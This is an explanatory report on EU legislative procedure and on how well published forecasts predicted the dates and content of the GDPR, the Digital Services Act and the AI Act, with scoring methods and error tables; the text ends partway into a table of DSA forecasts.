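# How well observers have forecast the content and timing of major EU technology laws

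## How an EU law is made, and how a forecast of one can be scored

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union laws on technology. The GDPR governs what organisations may do with personal data. The DSA gives online platforms duties over illegal content, advertising and the protection of minors. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. All three are regulations, which bind people and companies directly, without each country first passing its own version.

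The quickest of the three took just under two years from proposal to signature, and the slowest took more than four. During that time, officials, lawyers, journalists and users of forecasting websites published predictions of when each law would arrive and what it would contain. Checking those predictions requires some knowledge of the procedure, because the EU makes a law in steps spread over months, and people use words like "passed" and "adopted" for several of them.

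### From proposal to application

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal and sends it to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Parliament and the Council must then agree on the same text in up to three rounds, called readings.

Each institution first decides its own negotiating position. In Parliament, the committee responsible appoints a member, the rapporteur, to draft changes, and the text that the committee or the full Parliament then approves is Parliament's mandate. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 187 committee mandates at first reading between 2019 and 2024. Opponents challenged 20 of them before the full Parliament and lost every time, so the committee's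 vote almost always settles Parliament's starting position. In the Council, national experts go through the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors, who meet as a committee called Coreper, take the political ones. The result is usually a "general approach" (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*).

The first reading has no deadline. Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets time limits only from the second reading on, when each institution has three months, plus one more if it asks. This matters for forecasting because 86% of the laws of 2019 to 2024 finished at first reading. Parliament voted its position on the GDPR on 12 March 2014, and the Council took another fifteen months to reach its general approach, on 15 June 2015, according to ISW Legal's *GDPR Timeline of Events*.

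Once both positions exist, negotiators from Parliament and the Council meet behind closed doors, with the Commission present, in meetings called trilogues. They work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's text and one for the compromise as it develops. Parliament held 973 trilogues across 415 files in the 2019–2024 term. Of those files, 118 had none, and the rest averaged a little over three each. The AI Act had trilogues in five different months of 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

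A successful trilogue produces a provisional agreement, which both institutions must still approve and nearly always do. Del Monte cites an EU court judgment which found that they adopt most such deals "without substantial amendment". Members of Parliament may table changes, but adopting even one would send the text back to the Council. For the AI Act, the approvals took over five months. According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, ambassadors backed the final text on 2 February 2024, two committees on 13 February and the full Parliament on 13 March. Lawyers and linguists then checked the wording, and ministers voted on 21 May.

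The last votes can come in a different order. Parliament had fixed its first-reading position on the GDPR long before the deal was reached, so the Council adopted the deal as its own position on 8 April 2016, and Parliament approved that position on 14 April. Officials call this an early second reading, and the other 14% of laws in the 2019–2024 term passed this way.

The remaining steps are formal but take time. The presidents of the two institutions sign the act, the Official Journal (the EU's gazette) publishes it, and it enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless the text sets another date. The law then exists, but its duties start to bind on its date of application, which the law sets and which may be years later.

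### Five answers to "when will it pass?"

Someone forecasting in 2021 when the AI Act would pass could have given any of at least five dates and been right: 9 December 2023 (provisional agreement), 21 May 2024 (final vote), 13 June 2024 (signature), 1 August 2024 (entry into force) or 2 August 2026 (general application). The last date is almost 32 months after the first.

| Law | Proposal | Provisional agreement | Signature | Entry into force | General application | Months from proposal to signature |
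|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 Jan 2012 | 15 Dec 2015 | 27 Apr 2016 | 24 May 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 51 |
| DSA | 15 Dec 2020 | 23 Apr 2022 | 19 Oct 2022 | 16 Nov 2022 | 17 Feb 2024 | 22 |
| AI Act | 21 Apr 2021 | 9 Dec 2023 | 13 Jun 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2026 | 38 |

The last two dates in each row come from the entries *Personal data protection* (2016), *Digital Services Act* (2022) and *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) in the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's public register of files. The signature dates come from the acts.

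The DSA and the AI Act apply in stages, so a single date of general application simplifies their timing. Some DSA provisions applied from 16 November 2022. The AI Act's first bans applied from February 2025, and a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Official records contain errors, so every date is worth checking twice. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, an entry in the EU's legal database, dates the AI Act proposal to 22 April 2021, while the Council of the EU's *Timeline* on artificial intelligence dates it to 21 April. Parliament's account of the AI Act dates Parliament's final vote to March 2023 in one paragraph and, correctly, to March 2024 in another. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) dates the adoption of the Digital Omnibus on AI to 29 May 2026, a month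 before the Council approved it on 29 June.

Sources use "adopted" and "came into force" for different events. EUR-Lex puts the label "adoption of the legislative act" beside Parliament's vote of 14 April 2016 for the GDPR, but beside the Council's vote of 21 May 2024 for the AI Act. Agence Europe's *EU legislation on digital services comes into force* reported that the DSA "was adopted on 5 July", the day of Parliament's vote, three months before the Council approved it. The Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Digital Services Act/DSA* announced that the DSA "came into force" on 17 February 2024, which was its application date. From here on, adoption means signature, because every act has exactly one signature date and Parliament's statistics on the length of procedures also stop there.

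The three laws in the table took 47, 16 and 32 months to go from proposal to provisional agreement, but only four to six months to go from there to signature. The date of a law is therefore much easier to forecast after the provisional agreement than before it.

### Scoring a date

The simplest score for a predicted date is the error in months, which is the actual month minus the predicted month. A positive error means the law came later than forecast. If a forecast names a span, such as a quarter, the predicted month is the one in that span nearest the actual date, so a date inside the span scores zero.

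The error in a timing forecast depends on which event counts as the end point. A Future of Privacy Forum chart from March 2024 put both "formal adoption" and publication of the AI Act in May 2024. The Council did vote in May, so the error is zero if adoption means that vote. Signature came in June (+1 month) and publication in July (+2). The difference is larger for the GDPR, which the media-law blog Inforrm expected to "come into force in January 2018" in its post *EU agrees final text of General Data Protection Regulation* (2015). Taken literally, the error is −20, since the regulation entered into force in May 2016. The blog almost certainly meant application, which began in May 2018, and that makes the error +4. An error can also be negative because a step happened earlier than planned. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, planned for April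 2024, had taken place in March, an error of −1 for the plan.

A forecast's error should be reported with its lead time, though even lead time can mislead. *Political agreement on EU data protection reforms* (2015), a December 2015 post on the law blog Data Protection Report, expected the GDPR to apply in the first quarter of 2018. The forecast was made 29 months ahead and was two months out. The negotiators had already settled on a two-year gap before application, so the blog only had to estimate how quickly the last votes and publication would follow, a matter of a few months.

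Some forecasts give only a minimum, such as "at least two years". If made on the day each law was proposed, that forecast would have been right about the time to signature for the GDPR and the AI Act, and wrong for the DSA by less than two months. It would have been right about the time to application for all three laws, and would still have been right if the GDPR had taken twenty years, so a company could learn almost nothing from it about when to hire a compliance team. A forecast of "between two and three years" to signature would have been more informative, but wrong for all three laws. Open-ended claims are therefore scored as right or wrong, without an error in months, and a string of correct ones should not count as skill.

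### Scoring a probability

Some forecasters give a probability instead of a date, for example a 90% chance that a law is in place by a set day. The usual measure of these forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

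A hypothetical forecast gives a 90% chance that "the AI Act will be law by 30 June 2024". If "law" means signed, the event happened, and the forecast gets an excellent score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it means in force, the event did not happen, and the forecast gets a very poor score of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Forecasting platforms write long resolution rules for their questions to avoid this ambiguity.

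A forecaster's score on a set of questions is the average of the scores on each one. A forecaster who gave 90%, 70% and 20% to three events, of which only the first occurred, scores 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, or 0.18 on average. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25 without knowing anything about the EU, so 0.25 is a natural benchmark. A harder benchmark is the score from forecasting the base rate, which is how often comparable events happened in the past.

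Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging towards the middle therefore makes the expected score worse. With only three laws to judge by, however, luck can still outweigh skill, because an event with an 80% forecast should fail to happen one time in five.

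### Scoring a claim about content

Predictions about what a law will contain have to be scored more crudely, by checking whether the predicted rule is in the final text and how strong it is. One example is the prediction that the AI Act will ban live facial recognition by the police. The final act does prohibit real-time biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, but it makes exceptions for finding victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack and identifying suspects in serious cases, so the rule is weaker than predicted. The same is true of a prediction that the GDPR would set the age at which children can consent to online services at 16, because the regulation lets member states lower it to 13.

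When a prediction was made matters as much for a law's content as for its dates. A prediction that only repeats the Commission's proposal assumes that nobody will change that part, and one made after the provisional agreement mostly requires reading the deal. Rules added late in the negotiations are harder to predict. For example, the DSA lets the Commission act on very large platforms in a crisis. Negotiators added this mechanism in trilogue in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began after Parliament and the Council had fixed their positions. Hardly anyone could have predicted it in December 2020, when the Commission proposed the law. Marking predictions right or wrong would miss such a rule, so the score also has to count important rules that no one predicted.

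### Which predictions are left to score

The record includes only predictions that were public, dated and made before the outcome. Recollections of what "everyone expected" do not qualify, however plausible. The predictions that remain are still not a fair sample of what people thought.

Old forecasts can disappear because firms take down client notes and institutions overwrite their pages. A post by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) on the DSA is dated 5 March 2021 but includes the Official Journal reference from October 2022, so its date does not show when any given line was written. Authors have more reason to update a forecast that failed than one that came true, so the surviving forecasts probably look more accurate than the full set would.

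Official targets pose a different problem because they are partly meant to create pressure. The European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government, asked for negotiations on the GDPR to finish by the end of 2015. The deal came on 15 December, and the Council of the EU noted in its press release *EU data protection reform* (2015) that this was in line with the request. This may not show foresight, because governments are a party to the negotiations and had helped to bring the date about. A missed target is just as hard to interpret, because the people who set it may never have thought it likely to be met. Targets should be recorded, but separately from forecasts by people with no hand in the result. Some targets cannot be scored at all because they give no date. In October 2021, for example, EU leaders wanted agreement on the DSA "as soon as possible", according to the Council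 of the EU's *Timeline* on digital services.

Press coverage is also likely to make the record of forecasts more extreme than opinion was at the time. A claim that a law is dead, or certain to pass by Christmas, makes a better headline than "probably next year, perhaps later". Other writers then quote the bold claims, and searches turn them up years later.

Law firms and specialist blogs publish most after the deal, when clients start to ask. The notes by Data Protection Report and Inforrm date from the days after the GDPR agreement, and the Future of Privacy Forum's chart came three months after the AI Act agreement. Forecasts made that late are almost bound to have small errors, and averaging them with forecasts made at the time of the proposal would hide how poor the early ones were.

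## Published predictions of the GDPR, 2012 to 2016

In a policy paper published with its GDPR proposal on 25 January 2012, the Commission promised to work for an agreement "by the end of 2012". Negotiators reached agreement on 15 December 2015, almost three years after that target, and the regulation was signed in April 2016. In the meantime, EU leaders and officials named several more target dates, and lawyers, academics and the UK's data protection regulator published forecasts.

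### Official targets

In early 2013 the Commission was aiming to finish the data protection reform by the European elections of mid-2014. *The Proposed EU Data Protection Regulation One Year Later* (Burton, Kuner and Pateraki, 2013) reported that Viviane Reding, the Commission vice-president in charge of the reform, was keen to meet that date.

Early drafts of the conclusions for the October 2013 summit of national leaders called for the law by "Spring 2014", according to the civil liberties group Statewatch. A later draft had "during 2014", and the final version had "by 2015". Privacy Laws & Business' *Critical times for EU DP draft Regulation* quotes the leaders as writing that timely adoption was essential for completing the EU's digital single market by 2015, so strictly 2015 was the target date for the market, not for the law.

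People read the sentence in three ways. The French president, François Hollande, took it to mean the beginning of 2015, according to Pinsent Masons' *Data protection reforms delayed but 2015 deadline gives time*. The Commission, in a memo quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK set to continue its filibuster*, took it to mean "in any event before 2015". Reding's spokeswoman, Mina Andreeva, spoke of enactment during 2015. The errors for these readings are +15, +16 and +4 months, respectively.

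In January 2014 the Commission, Parliament's rapporteurs and two Council presidencies agreed a roadmap under which the Council would settle its position by the end of June and the trilogues would finish by the end of the year (Hogan Lovells, *Commissioner's Roadmap for Conclusion of EU Data Protection Reform Package Announced*, 2014). On 6 June ministers agreed only a partial position, covering matters such as transfers of data abroad (Wired-Gov, *Greek Presidency reaches agreement on Data Protection, Insolvency*, 2014). Reding said that day that she was confident of concluding the reform by the end of the year (Agence Europe, *One year after Snowden EU strides forward on data protection*). A new Commission took office that autumn, and its president told the commissioners responsible to get the law adopted by May 2015, the law firm Olswang (2014) reported.

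| Date set | Who set it | Target | Outcome | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2012 | Commission | Agreement by end of 2012 | Dec 2015 | +36 |
| By Jan 2013 | Reding | Law complete by the June 2014 elections | Apr 2016 | +22 |
| Oct 2013 | EU leaders | Adoption "by 2015", in Hollande's reading | Apr 2016 | +15 |
| Jan 2014 | Commission, rapporteurs, presidencies | Council position by end of June 2014 | June 2015 | +12 |
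| Jan 2014 | Commission, rapporteurs, presidencies | Trilogues finished by end of 2014 | Dec 2015 | +12 |
| Late 2014 | New Commission president | Adoption by May 2015 | Apr 2016 | +11 |
| Mid-2015 | The three institutions | Trilogues finished by Dec 2015 | Dec 2015 | 0 |

The errors shrink from row to row, mainly because less time remained. In January 2012 the Commission allowed 11 months for work that took 47. In January 2014 the roadmap allowed 11 months for work that took 23, and the target of late 2014 allowed about five months for work that took 16. Officials kept allowing about a quarter to a half of the time required until the Council had a position and the trilogues could start.

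These are missed targets, a lesser fault than missed forecasts. Reding probably knew the dates were ambitious. In January 2014 she pointed out that the previous data protection law, the 1995 directive, had taken five years, and said finishing by the end of 2014 would be a "good result" (Decision Marketing, 2014). National Law Review's *New Timeline for Adoption of Definitive EU Data Protection Regulation* (2014) called her date "aspirational". Kathryn Wynn of Pinsent Masons still welcomed the 2015 date, because the reform might have lost momentum without a deadline.

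### Forecasts from outside the negotiations

In 2012, lawyers mostly predicted the minimum time the GDPR would take. Christopher Kuner, a Brussels lawyer, wrote in Bloomberg Law's *The European Commission's Proposed Data Protection Regulation* (2012) that the process would take at least one to two years, and called the Commission's own date "highly optimistic". A law firm wrote in a newsletter on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, that adoption would take at least two years and that it would probably be two more before the rules applied. Clifford Chance's *The new world of EU data protection regulation* predicted that the law would not take effect for at least three years, and "probably rather longer"; the wait was 76 months.

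A year later, Burton and colleagues expected the law to take at least two more years. They noted that most observers had expected it to take at least two years in total, while one senior national official had said it might take up to ten. All these claims were right, but they were too open-ended to show forecasting skill.

Forecasters who gave dates in 2013 did badly. In April, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2013) reported that people had hoped for adoption by the end of the year, but that some now thought mid-March 2014 more realistic, with the rules in force in spring 2016. IAPP's *Hold your horses* reported that after Parliament's committee voted in October, many observers felt the law would "certainly" pass before the May 2014 elections. EU leaders dropped the spring date at a summit a few days later. That autumn, Osborne Clarke recalled that at least one leading expert had also been confident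 of adoption in early 2014.

The forecasts of early 2014 were more cautious. In *The Proposed EU Data Protection Regulation Two Years Later*, Kuner, Burton and Pateraki (2014) put the earliest possible agreement at the end of 2014 or early 2015. Another law firm, writing on Mondaq, expected the regulation to be adopted in 2015 and take effect in 2017. Nikolaus Forgó, a law professor in Germany, wrote in an editorial, probably *Und täglich grüßt die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2014), that the final decision could come as late as 2016 or 2017 and the regulation could take effect in 2018 or 2019.

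In *European ministers largely agree on international aspects of future data protection regulation* (2014), the journalist Monika Ermert raised such late dates with Andreeva, who rejected them. The ranges Forgó predicted included both actual dates. Andreeva predicted adoption in 2015, and it came four months after that year ended.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made the longest series of forecasts. Its deputy commissioner, David Smith, told a conference in spring 2014 that he would be "astounded" if the law passed that year, and that he expected no change before 2017 (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO's David Smith Predicts New Data Protection Laws by 2017* (2014)). In early 2015 Smith wrote that optimists were hoping for a deal by the end of the year, but that the first half of 2016 might be more realistic, with the rules applying "some time in 2018".

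That spring the Brussels lawyer Olivier Proust wrote in *The EU Data Protection Regulation Is On Its Way … But When?* that adoption before the end of 2015 was very unlikely. But his conclusion allowed for adoption in 2016 or "possibly even end of 2015", and for late 2016 or 2017 if Parliament and the Council had to go to a conciliation committee, the last stage of the procedure.

The ICO became more pessimistic as the negotiations neared their end. Electric Marketing's *EU Regulation On Data Protection Unlikely To Become UK Law Before 2019* reported that by mid-2015 the ICO expected the two-year run-in to start at the end of 2016, and therefore expected no enforcement before 2019. In September Smith again thought the end of 2016 more realistic than the optimists' dates (Osborne Clarke 2015). Even after the deal, the ICO hoped for final agreement "around July", according to a newsletter that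 the ESP Coalition published in early 2016. Parliament's last vote came in April.

In the table below, "end of" a year counts as December and "spring" as March to May. "In force" refers to when the GDPR would start to apply, since these writers wanted to know when companies would have to comply.

| Date made | Who | Forecast | Outcome | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2012 | Kuner, in Bloomberg Law | At least 1–2 years to complete | 51 months | Right |
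| 2012 | Newsletter on Mondaq | At least 2 years to adoption | 51 months | Right |
| 2012 | Clifford Chance | At least 3 years to application | 76 months | Right |
| Jan 2013 | Burton and colleagues | At least 2 more years | 39 months | Right |
| Apr 2013 | Earlier hope, in Osborne Clarke | Adoption by end of 2013 | Apr 2016 | +28 |
| Apr 2013 | Revised view, in Osborne Clarke | Adoption in March 2014 | Apr 2016 | +25 |
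| Apr 2013 | Osborne Clarke | In force in spring 2016 | May 2018 | +24 |
| Oct 2013 | "Many observers", in IAPP | Adoption before the May 2014 elections | Apr 2016 | +23 |
| Jan 2014 | Kuner and colleagues | Agreement at the earliest in late 2014 | Dec 2015 | Right |
| Jan 2014 | Forgó, in Ermert | Decision in 2016 or 2017 | Apr 2016 | 0 |
| Jan 2014 | Forgó, in Ermert | Effect in 2018 or 2019 | May 2018 | 0 |
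| Early 2014 | Law firm on Mondaq | Adoption in 2015 | Apr 2016 | +4 |
| Early 2014 | Law firm on Mondaq | In force in 2017 | May 2018 | +5 |
| Spring 2014 | Smith, in Infosecurity Magazine | No change in the law before 2017 | May 2018 | Right |
| Dec 2014 | Olswang | In force as soon as May 2017 | May 2018 | +12 |
| Early 2015 | Smith | Agreement in first half of 2016 | Dec 2015 | −1 |
| Early 2015 | Smith | New rules running in 2018 | May 2018 | 0 |
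| Spring 2015 | Proust | Adoption in 2015 very unlikely | Apr 2016 | Right |
| Mid-2015 | ICO, in Electric Marketing | Enforcement from early 2019 | May 2018 | −8 |
| Sept 2015 | Smith, in Osborne Clarke | Final by end of 2016 | Apr 2016 | −8 |
| Early 2016 | ICO, in ESP Coalition | Final agreement around July 2016 | Apr 2016 | −3 |

Some of these scores look better than they should because the predictions covered long periods. The law firm on Mondaq scores +4 for "adoption in 2015", but its own detailed timetable had the process ending in early 2015, an error of about a year. Forgó's perfect scores rest on two-year spans, and by Ermert's account he wrote only that the decision "could" come that late. Olswang's date depended on the EU meeting its official target of May 2015, so the firm's error came from that target.

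Every forecast made before 2015 was either correct or too early, while those made from early 2015 were either correct or too late. Smith said he had watched the optimists fail for three years, and he expected the same of the trilogues. But the trilogues kept to their timetable, and the optimists he doubted correctly predicted the date of the deal. All the forecasts that were too late came from the ICO, however, so they may reflect one office's caution rather than a general change of mood.

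The errors shrank as the law advanced. Forecasts from 2013 missed by about two years, those from 2014 by a year or less, and those from 2015 by at most eight months. The improvement is smaller relative to the time left before signature. In September 2015, for example, Smith's preferred date was fifteen months away, but the law was signed seven months later.

Lawyers and academics made more accurate predictions than officials when they disagreed with the official timetable, as in early 2014, and were about as wrong as officials when they repeated it. Once the trilogues began, officials' predictions were more accurate, as one would expect, since they were running the negotiations.

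### What held the law up

The GDPR took 51 months from proposal to signature. Parliament took 26 months to vote its position, the Council took another 15 to reach its own, the trilogues took six and the formal steps took four.

The number of amendments delayed Parliament. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green rapporteur, proposed 350 changes in a draft report in January 2013. Other members then tabled thousands more, and sources put the total at over 3,000 (Osborne Clarke), almost 4,000 (Kuner and colleagues) or more than 4,000 (Proust). Companies had lobbied hard, and Albrecht told *Le Monde* that more than 80% of the proposals from outside Parliament came from business, mostly Silicon Valley. The committee had tentatively scheduled its vote for April 2013 but held it in October. The full Parliament voted in March 2014, about nine months later than the lawyers had expected at the start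 of 2013.

The Council moved even more slowly. Its working group began going through the text article by article, mostly covering the first ten articles with Denmark in the chair in the first half of 2012 and reaching Article 40 of 91 under Cyprus by the end of the year. Governments attached reservations to many of the tentative conclusions, and any of them could reopen a settled chapter under the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The first reading also had no deadline to make them finish.

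Member states also disagreed about whether they wanted the law at all. Kuner and colleagues listed France, Italy and Spain among the countries that wanted a quick agreement, and Denmark, Sweden and the UK among those completely opposed to the regulation. Germany wanted to protect its own rules for public authorities. When the October 2013 summit delayed the law, Van Eecke and Marshall (2013) reported that the UK, the Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Germany, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary welcomed the extra time, while France, Poland, Spain and Italy did not.

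The Council determined the timing, although the amendments received more attention. Parliament had its position ready in March 2014, then waited 15 months for the Council to be ready to negotiate. If Parliament had voted in mid-2013 as planned, it would probably just have waited longer.

In January 2013, Burton and colleagues reported that the Council had got through less than half of the text in a year. At that pace, a first reading of all 91 articles would end around early 2014, and bargaining over the disputed parts would come after that. Adoption in 2013 was therefore implausible, though others still hoped for it. Nobody could tell from the articles how long the bargaining would last.

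The 1995 directive took five years to adopt, as Reding, Andreeva and Smith all mentioned. Someone who assumed the same for its successor would have predicted January 2017, an error of −9 months. Of the official targets set before mid-2015, only "by 2015" came closer, and only on Andreeva's reading of it as enactment at any time during that year. One past case is weak evidence, and only a minority of EU files take over three years, but this file had the same subject as the directive and much the same disagreements among governments.

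Several observers feared that the 2014 elections would disrupt the GDPR more than they did. Privacy Laws & Business warned that if the outgoing Commission did not finish, the text would "most likely be redrafted". Fieldfisher (2014), a law firm, expected the process to stop until a new Parliament and Commission were in place, and called adoption by 2015 "a very tall order". Kuner and colleagues doubted whether a more Eurosceptic Parliament would want such a law, but they also expected a vote before the elections to leave a "line in the sand". That last forecast was accurate, as the new Parliament kept the old one's position and nobody started the text over.

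### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies. Just before, the law's supporters had been gloomy. Albrecht said at the end of May that Parliament was only watering down existing law, and on 6 June Reding said that the 1995 level of protection was her "absolute red line". In July she called the disclosures a wake-up call and the reform "Europe's answer". Kuner and colleagues wrote in January 2014 that the disclosures had increased the pressure for final adoption, and that it was hard to imagine no agreement of some sort "in the coming months".

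The political scientist Agustín Rossi argues in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) that the revelations turned the debate in Parliament around. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers of the five largest member states and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. He argues that companies lost influence over members of Parliament as voters paid more attention. Parliament's committee approved a strict text in October 2013 with one vote against, and the full Parliament passed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10.

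The timing fits the claim that Snowden's disclosures made the law tougher, and so does the size of the fines, which the committee raised well above both the Commission's proposal and Albrecht's draft. But some of the tougher provisions predate the disclosures. The committee's best-known response to Snowden was a clause requiring a regulator's approval before a company hands European data to a foreign authority, and Albrecht's draft of January 2013 already contained a version of it. The disclosures won votes for the clause, particularly from conservatives who had been sceptical of the law.

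The Snowden disclosures did not speed up the Council. The summit postponed the law within days of the committee vote, and in January 2014 Ermert found that ministers still could not agree on a fast track. The deal came 30 months after the first disclosures. Some observers correctly expected the disclosures to strengthen Parliament's text, but those who expected an early law were wrong.

### Five contested clauses

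Forecasts of the GDPR's content are rarer than forecasts of its date, and few are precise enough to score. Five clauses that were disputed for years provide a fair test of the content forecasts.

| Clause | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, March 2014 | Council, June 2015 | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €1m or 2% of worldwide turnover | €100m or 5% | €1m or 2% | €20m or 4% |
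| One regulator per company | Regulator of the main establishment decides alone | Lead regulator decides, but must cooperate with the others | Lead regulator decides with the others; a board settles disputes | As the Council, in essence |
| Data protection officer | Public bodies, firms with 250 or more staff, firms whose core business is monitoring people | Public bodies, firms handling data on over 5,000 people a year, firms whose core business is monitoring or sensitive data | Optional, unless other EU or national law requires one | Public bodies, and organisations whose core business is large-scale monitoring or sensitive data |
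| Consent | "Explicit" | "Explicit" | "Unambiguous"; explicit for sensitive data | As the Council |
| Parental consent online | Under 13 | Under 13 | No fixed age | Under 16; states may lower it to 13 |

Smith said in spring 2014 that negotiators could still reduce Parliament's proposed maximum fine of 5% of turnover, and they did. The final 4%, which Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* also gives, is above the 3.5% midpoint between Parliament's figure and the Council's, while the fixed amount of €20m is far closer to the Council's. Smith's forecast was correct but cautious, since a figure that only Parliament supported was always likely to fall. Olswang also correctly warned clients in late 2014 that the sanctions would be "drastic".

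The idea of a single regulator nearly failed. Companies liked it because a firm active in several countries would answer only to the authority where it had its main office. In December 2013 the head of the Council's legal service called it a "very bad outcome" for individuals, who might have to pursue a complaint in another country. Reding said ministers had "moved backwards". Kuner and colleagues thought the objections might not rule the idea out completely.

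The best forecast of the GDPR's final form came from the June 2014 meeting of ministers. Agence Europe reported a proposal to give major disputes to a "super" committee built from the existing group of national regulators. The final regulation sets up such a body, the European Data Protection Board, which can settle disputes between regulators with binding decisions. By contrast, Kingsley Napley (2015) told clients three days after the deal that multinationals would be able to deal with one regulator. That is true of day-to-day supervision, but other countries' regulators can object to the lead regulator's decisions.

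The debate over data protection officers was mostly about numerical thresholds. The Commission proposed a threshold of 250 employees, Albrecht preferred 500 people whose data a firm handled in a year, and the committee raised that to 5,000. The UK government opposed compulsory officers outright, and in 2015 the ICO backed the Council's view that countries should decide for themselves whether to require them (Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO expects much more certainty on EU DP Regs* (2015)). Negotiators kept the duty but dropped every numerical threshold. They based the final rule on an organisation's core business, a less noticed criterion that was already in the Commission's proposal and that Albrecht had extended to sensitive data. None of the lawyers and officials above predicted this, although a reader of the drafts could have.

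The final wording on consent, at least, followed the Council's position. Smith had forecast in 2014 that burying consent in terms and conditions would no longer be good enough, and the final text does require a statement or a clear affirmative action. In 2015 the ICO recommended one high standard of consent everywhere, rather than "explicit" consent in some contexts and "unambiguous" consent in others. The final law uses both, depending on the context, but the ICO was not making a forecast, so this does not count as an error. Smith declined to predict how the trilogues would settle a related dispute over when companies may use data without consent, saying that "it would be foolish to try".

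The clearest miss was the children's age limit, because nobody was considering whether it would change. Clifford Chance reported the Commission's limit of 13 in 2012, and Parliament kept it. The Council left the age to other laws. In its 2015 comments on the Council's text, the ICO worried that age checks would lead companies to collect more identifying data about children, not that the limit might rise (Mondaq's *EU data protection reforms*). The age of 16 was introduced in trilogue and was in neither Parliament's nor the Council's negotiating position, so a forecaster who expected a result between the two would have got this clause wrong.

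## Published predictions of the Digital Services Act, 2020 to 2022

The Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020, together with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms may treat competitors and business customers. The DSA was signed 22 months later. Forecasters were much better at predicting when it would be adopted than they had been with the GDPR, but not at predicting when its duties would start.

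### Forecasts of the date

Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager estimated that finishing the DSA would take at least a year and a half, according to *ASG Analysis*, a client note from the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group. Law firms gave similar estimates. Clifford Chance's *The EU's Proposals for Far-Reaching Regulation of the Digital Sector* (2020) put adoption 18 to 24 months away at the earliest, Freshfields' *The Digital Services Act* estimated 18 to 24 months to settle the text, and Steptoe's *European Commission Unveils Ambitious and Far-Reaching Legislative Proposals* estimated up to two years.

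Albright Stonebridge expected adoption no earlier than 2023 because of the "slow EU legislative process". Politico expected the same, according to PYMNTS's *EU Reveals Details of Their Digital Services Act*. Both were wrong, because the act was signed in October 2022. Foo (2020) wrote in the Reuters article *Tough EU tech rules* that the process could take "months or even a year or more", a forecast so broad that almost any outcome would have fit it.

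Few of these writers compared the DSA's timetable with the GDPR's, and none predicted that it would take as long. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2021) noted in its comparison that the GDPR had taken four years to complete and two more before it applied, and that the ePrivacy Regulation, on the confidentiality of communications, was still unfinished after about four. But it thought that political appetite might speed up the DSA, and declined to name a date. Applying the GDPR's four years to the DSA would have given a forecast of December 2024, an error of −26 months.

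Freshfields expected a "protracted" process because of the recent fight over the EU's Copyright Directive, but the time range it gave was right. Meyer (2020), in *Big Tech risks big fines, and even breakup*, compared the two laws' fines and enforcement and wrote that the rules would take "years" to appear. Brookings' *What the European DSA and DMA proposals mean for online platforms* also gave a timescale of years. Both correctly predicted the law's duties and were nearly right about when it would arrive. Past delays made forecasters word their predictions cautiously, but most of those who gave numbers added little extra time.

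Later forecasts centred on the first half of 2022, when France would chair the Council. When the Commission proposed the rules, France's Europe minister, Clément Beaune, named that period as the occasion to complete them, Landaburu reported in the trade magazine *Le Moci*. In September 2021, Table.Media's *Vestager hopes for agreement on DMA and DSA in early spring* reported that Vestager wanted a deal the next spring and both laws in force on 1 January 2023. Wicker (2021), in *Online platforms*, thought 2022 likely. Agence Europe's *Thierry Breton confirms priorities of future French EU Council Presidency* reported that negotiations were difficult but a deal was expected by mid-2022.

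French politicians wanted the deal before their presidential election, which had rounds on 10 and 24 April 2022. Electron Libre's *DSA* reported that the digital minister, Cédric O, was pressing for mid-March, although the official aim was 30 June. Its headline called a deal before the election an "impossible deadline", because both sides would have to give up points they considered essential. Hausfeld's *France targets Big Tech in its Presidency of the Council* predicted that France would probably succeed. The deal came on 23 April, so the sceptics were wrong only if the deadline was the second round. The law firm Bird & Bird had called even June "very ambitious".

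In January 2022, Mathias Vermeulen of the data rights agency AWO told Hendrix (2022), in *What's Next for the Digital Services Act*, that he expected a deal around 8 April at the very earliest and otherwise by early summer. In March, Vestager said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager for the political agreement* that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act would both be published and in force "sometime in October". The Official Journal published both in October, but they entered into force in November.

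| Date made | Who | Forecast | Outcome | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | Vestager, in Albright Stonebridge Group | At least 18 months to finish | 22 months | Right |
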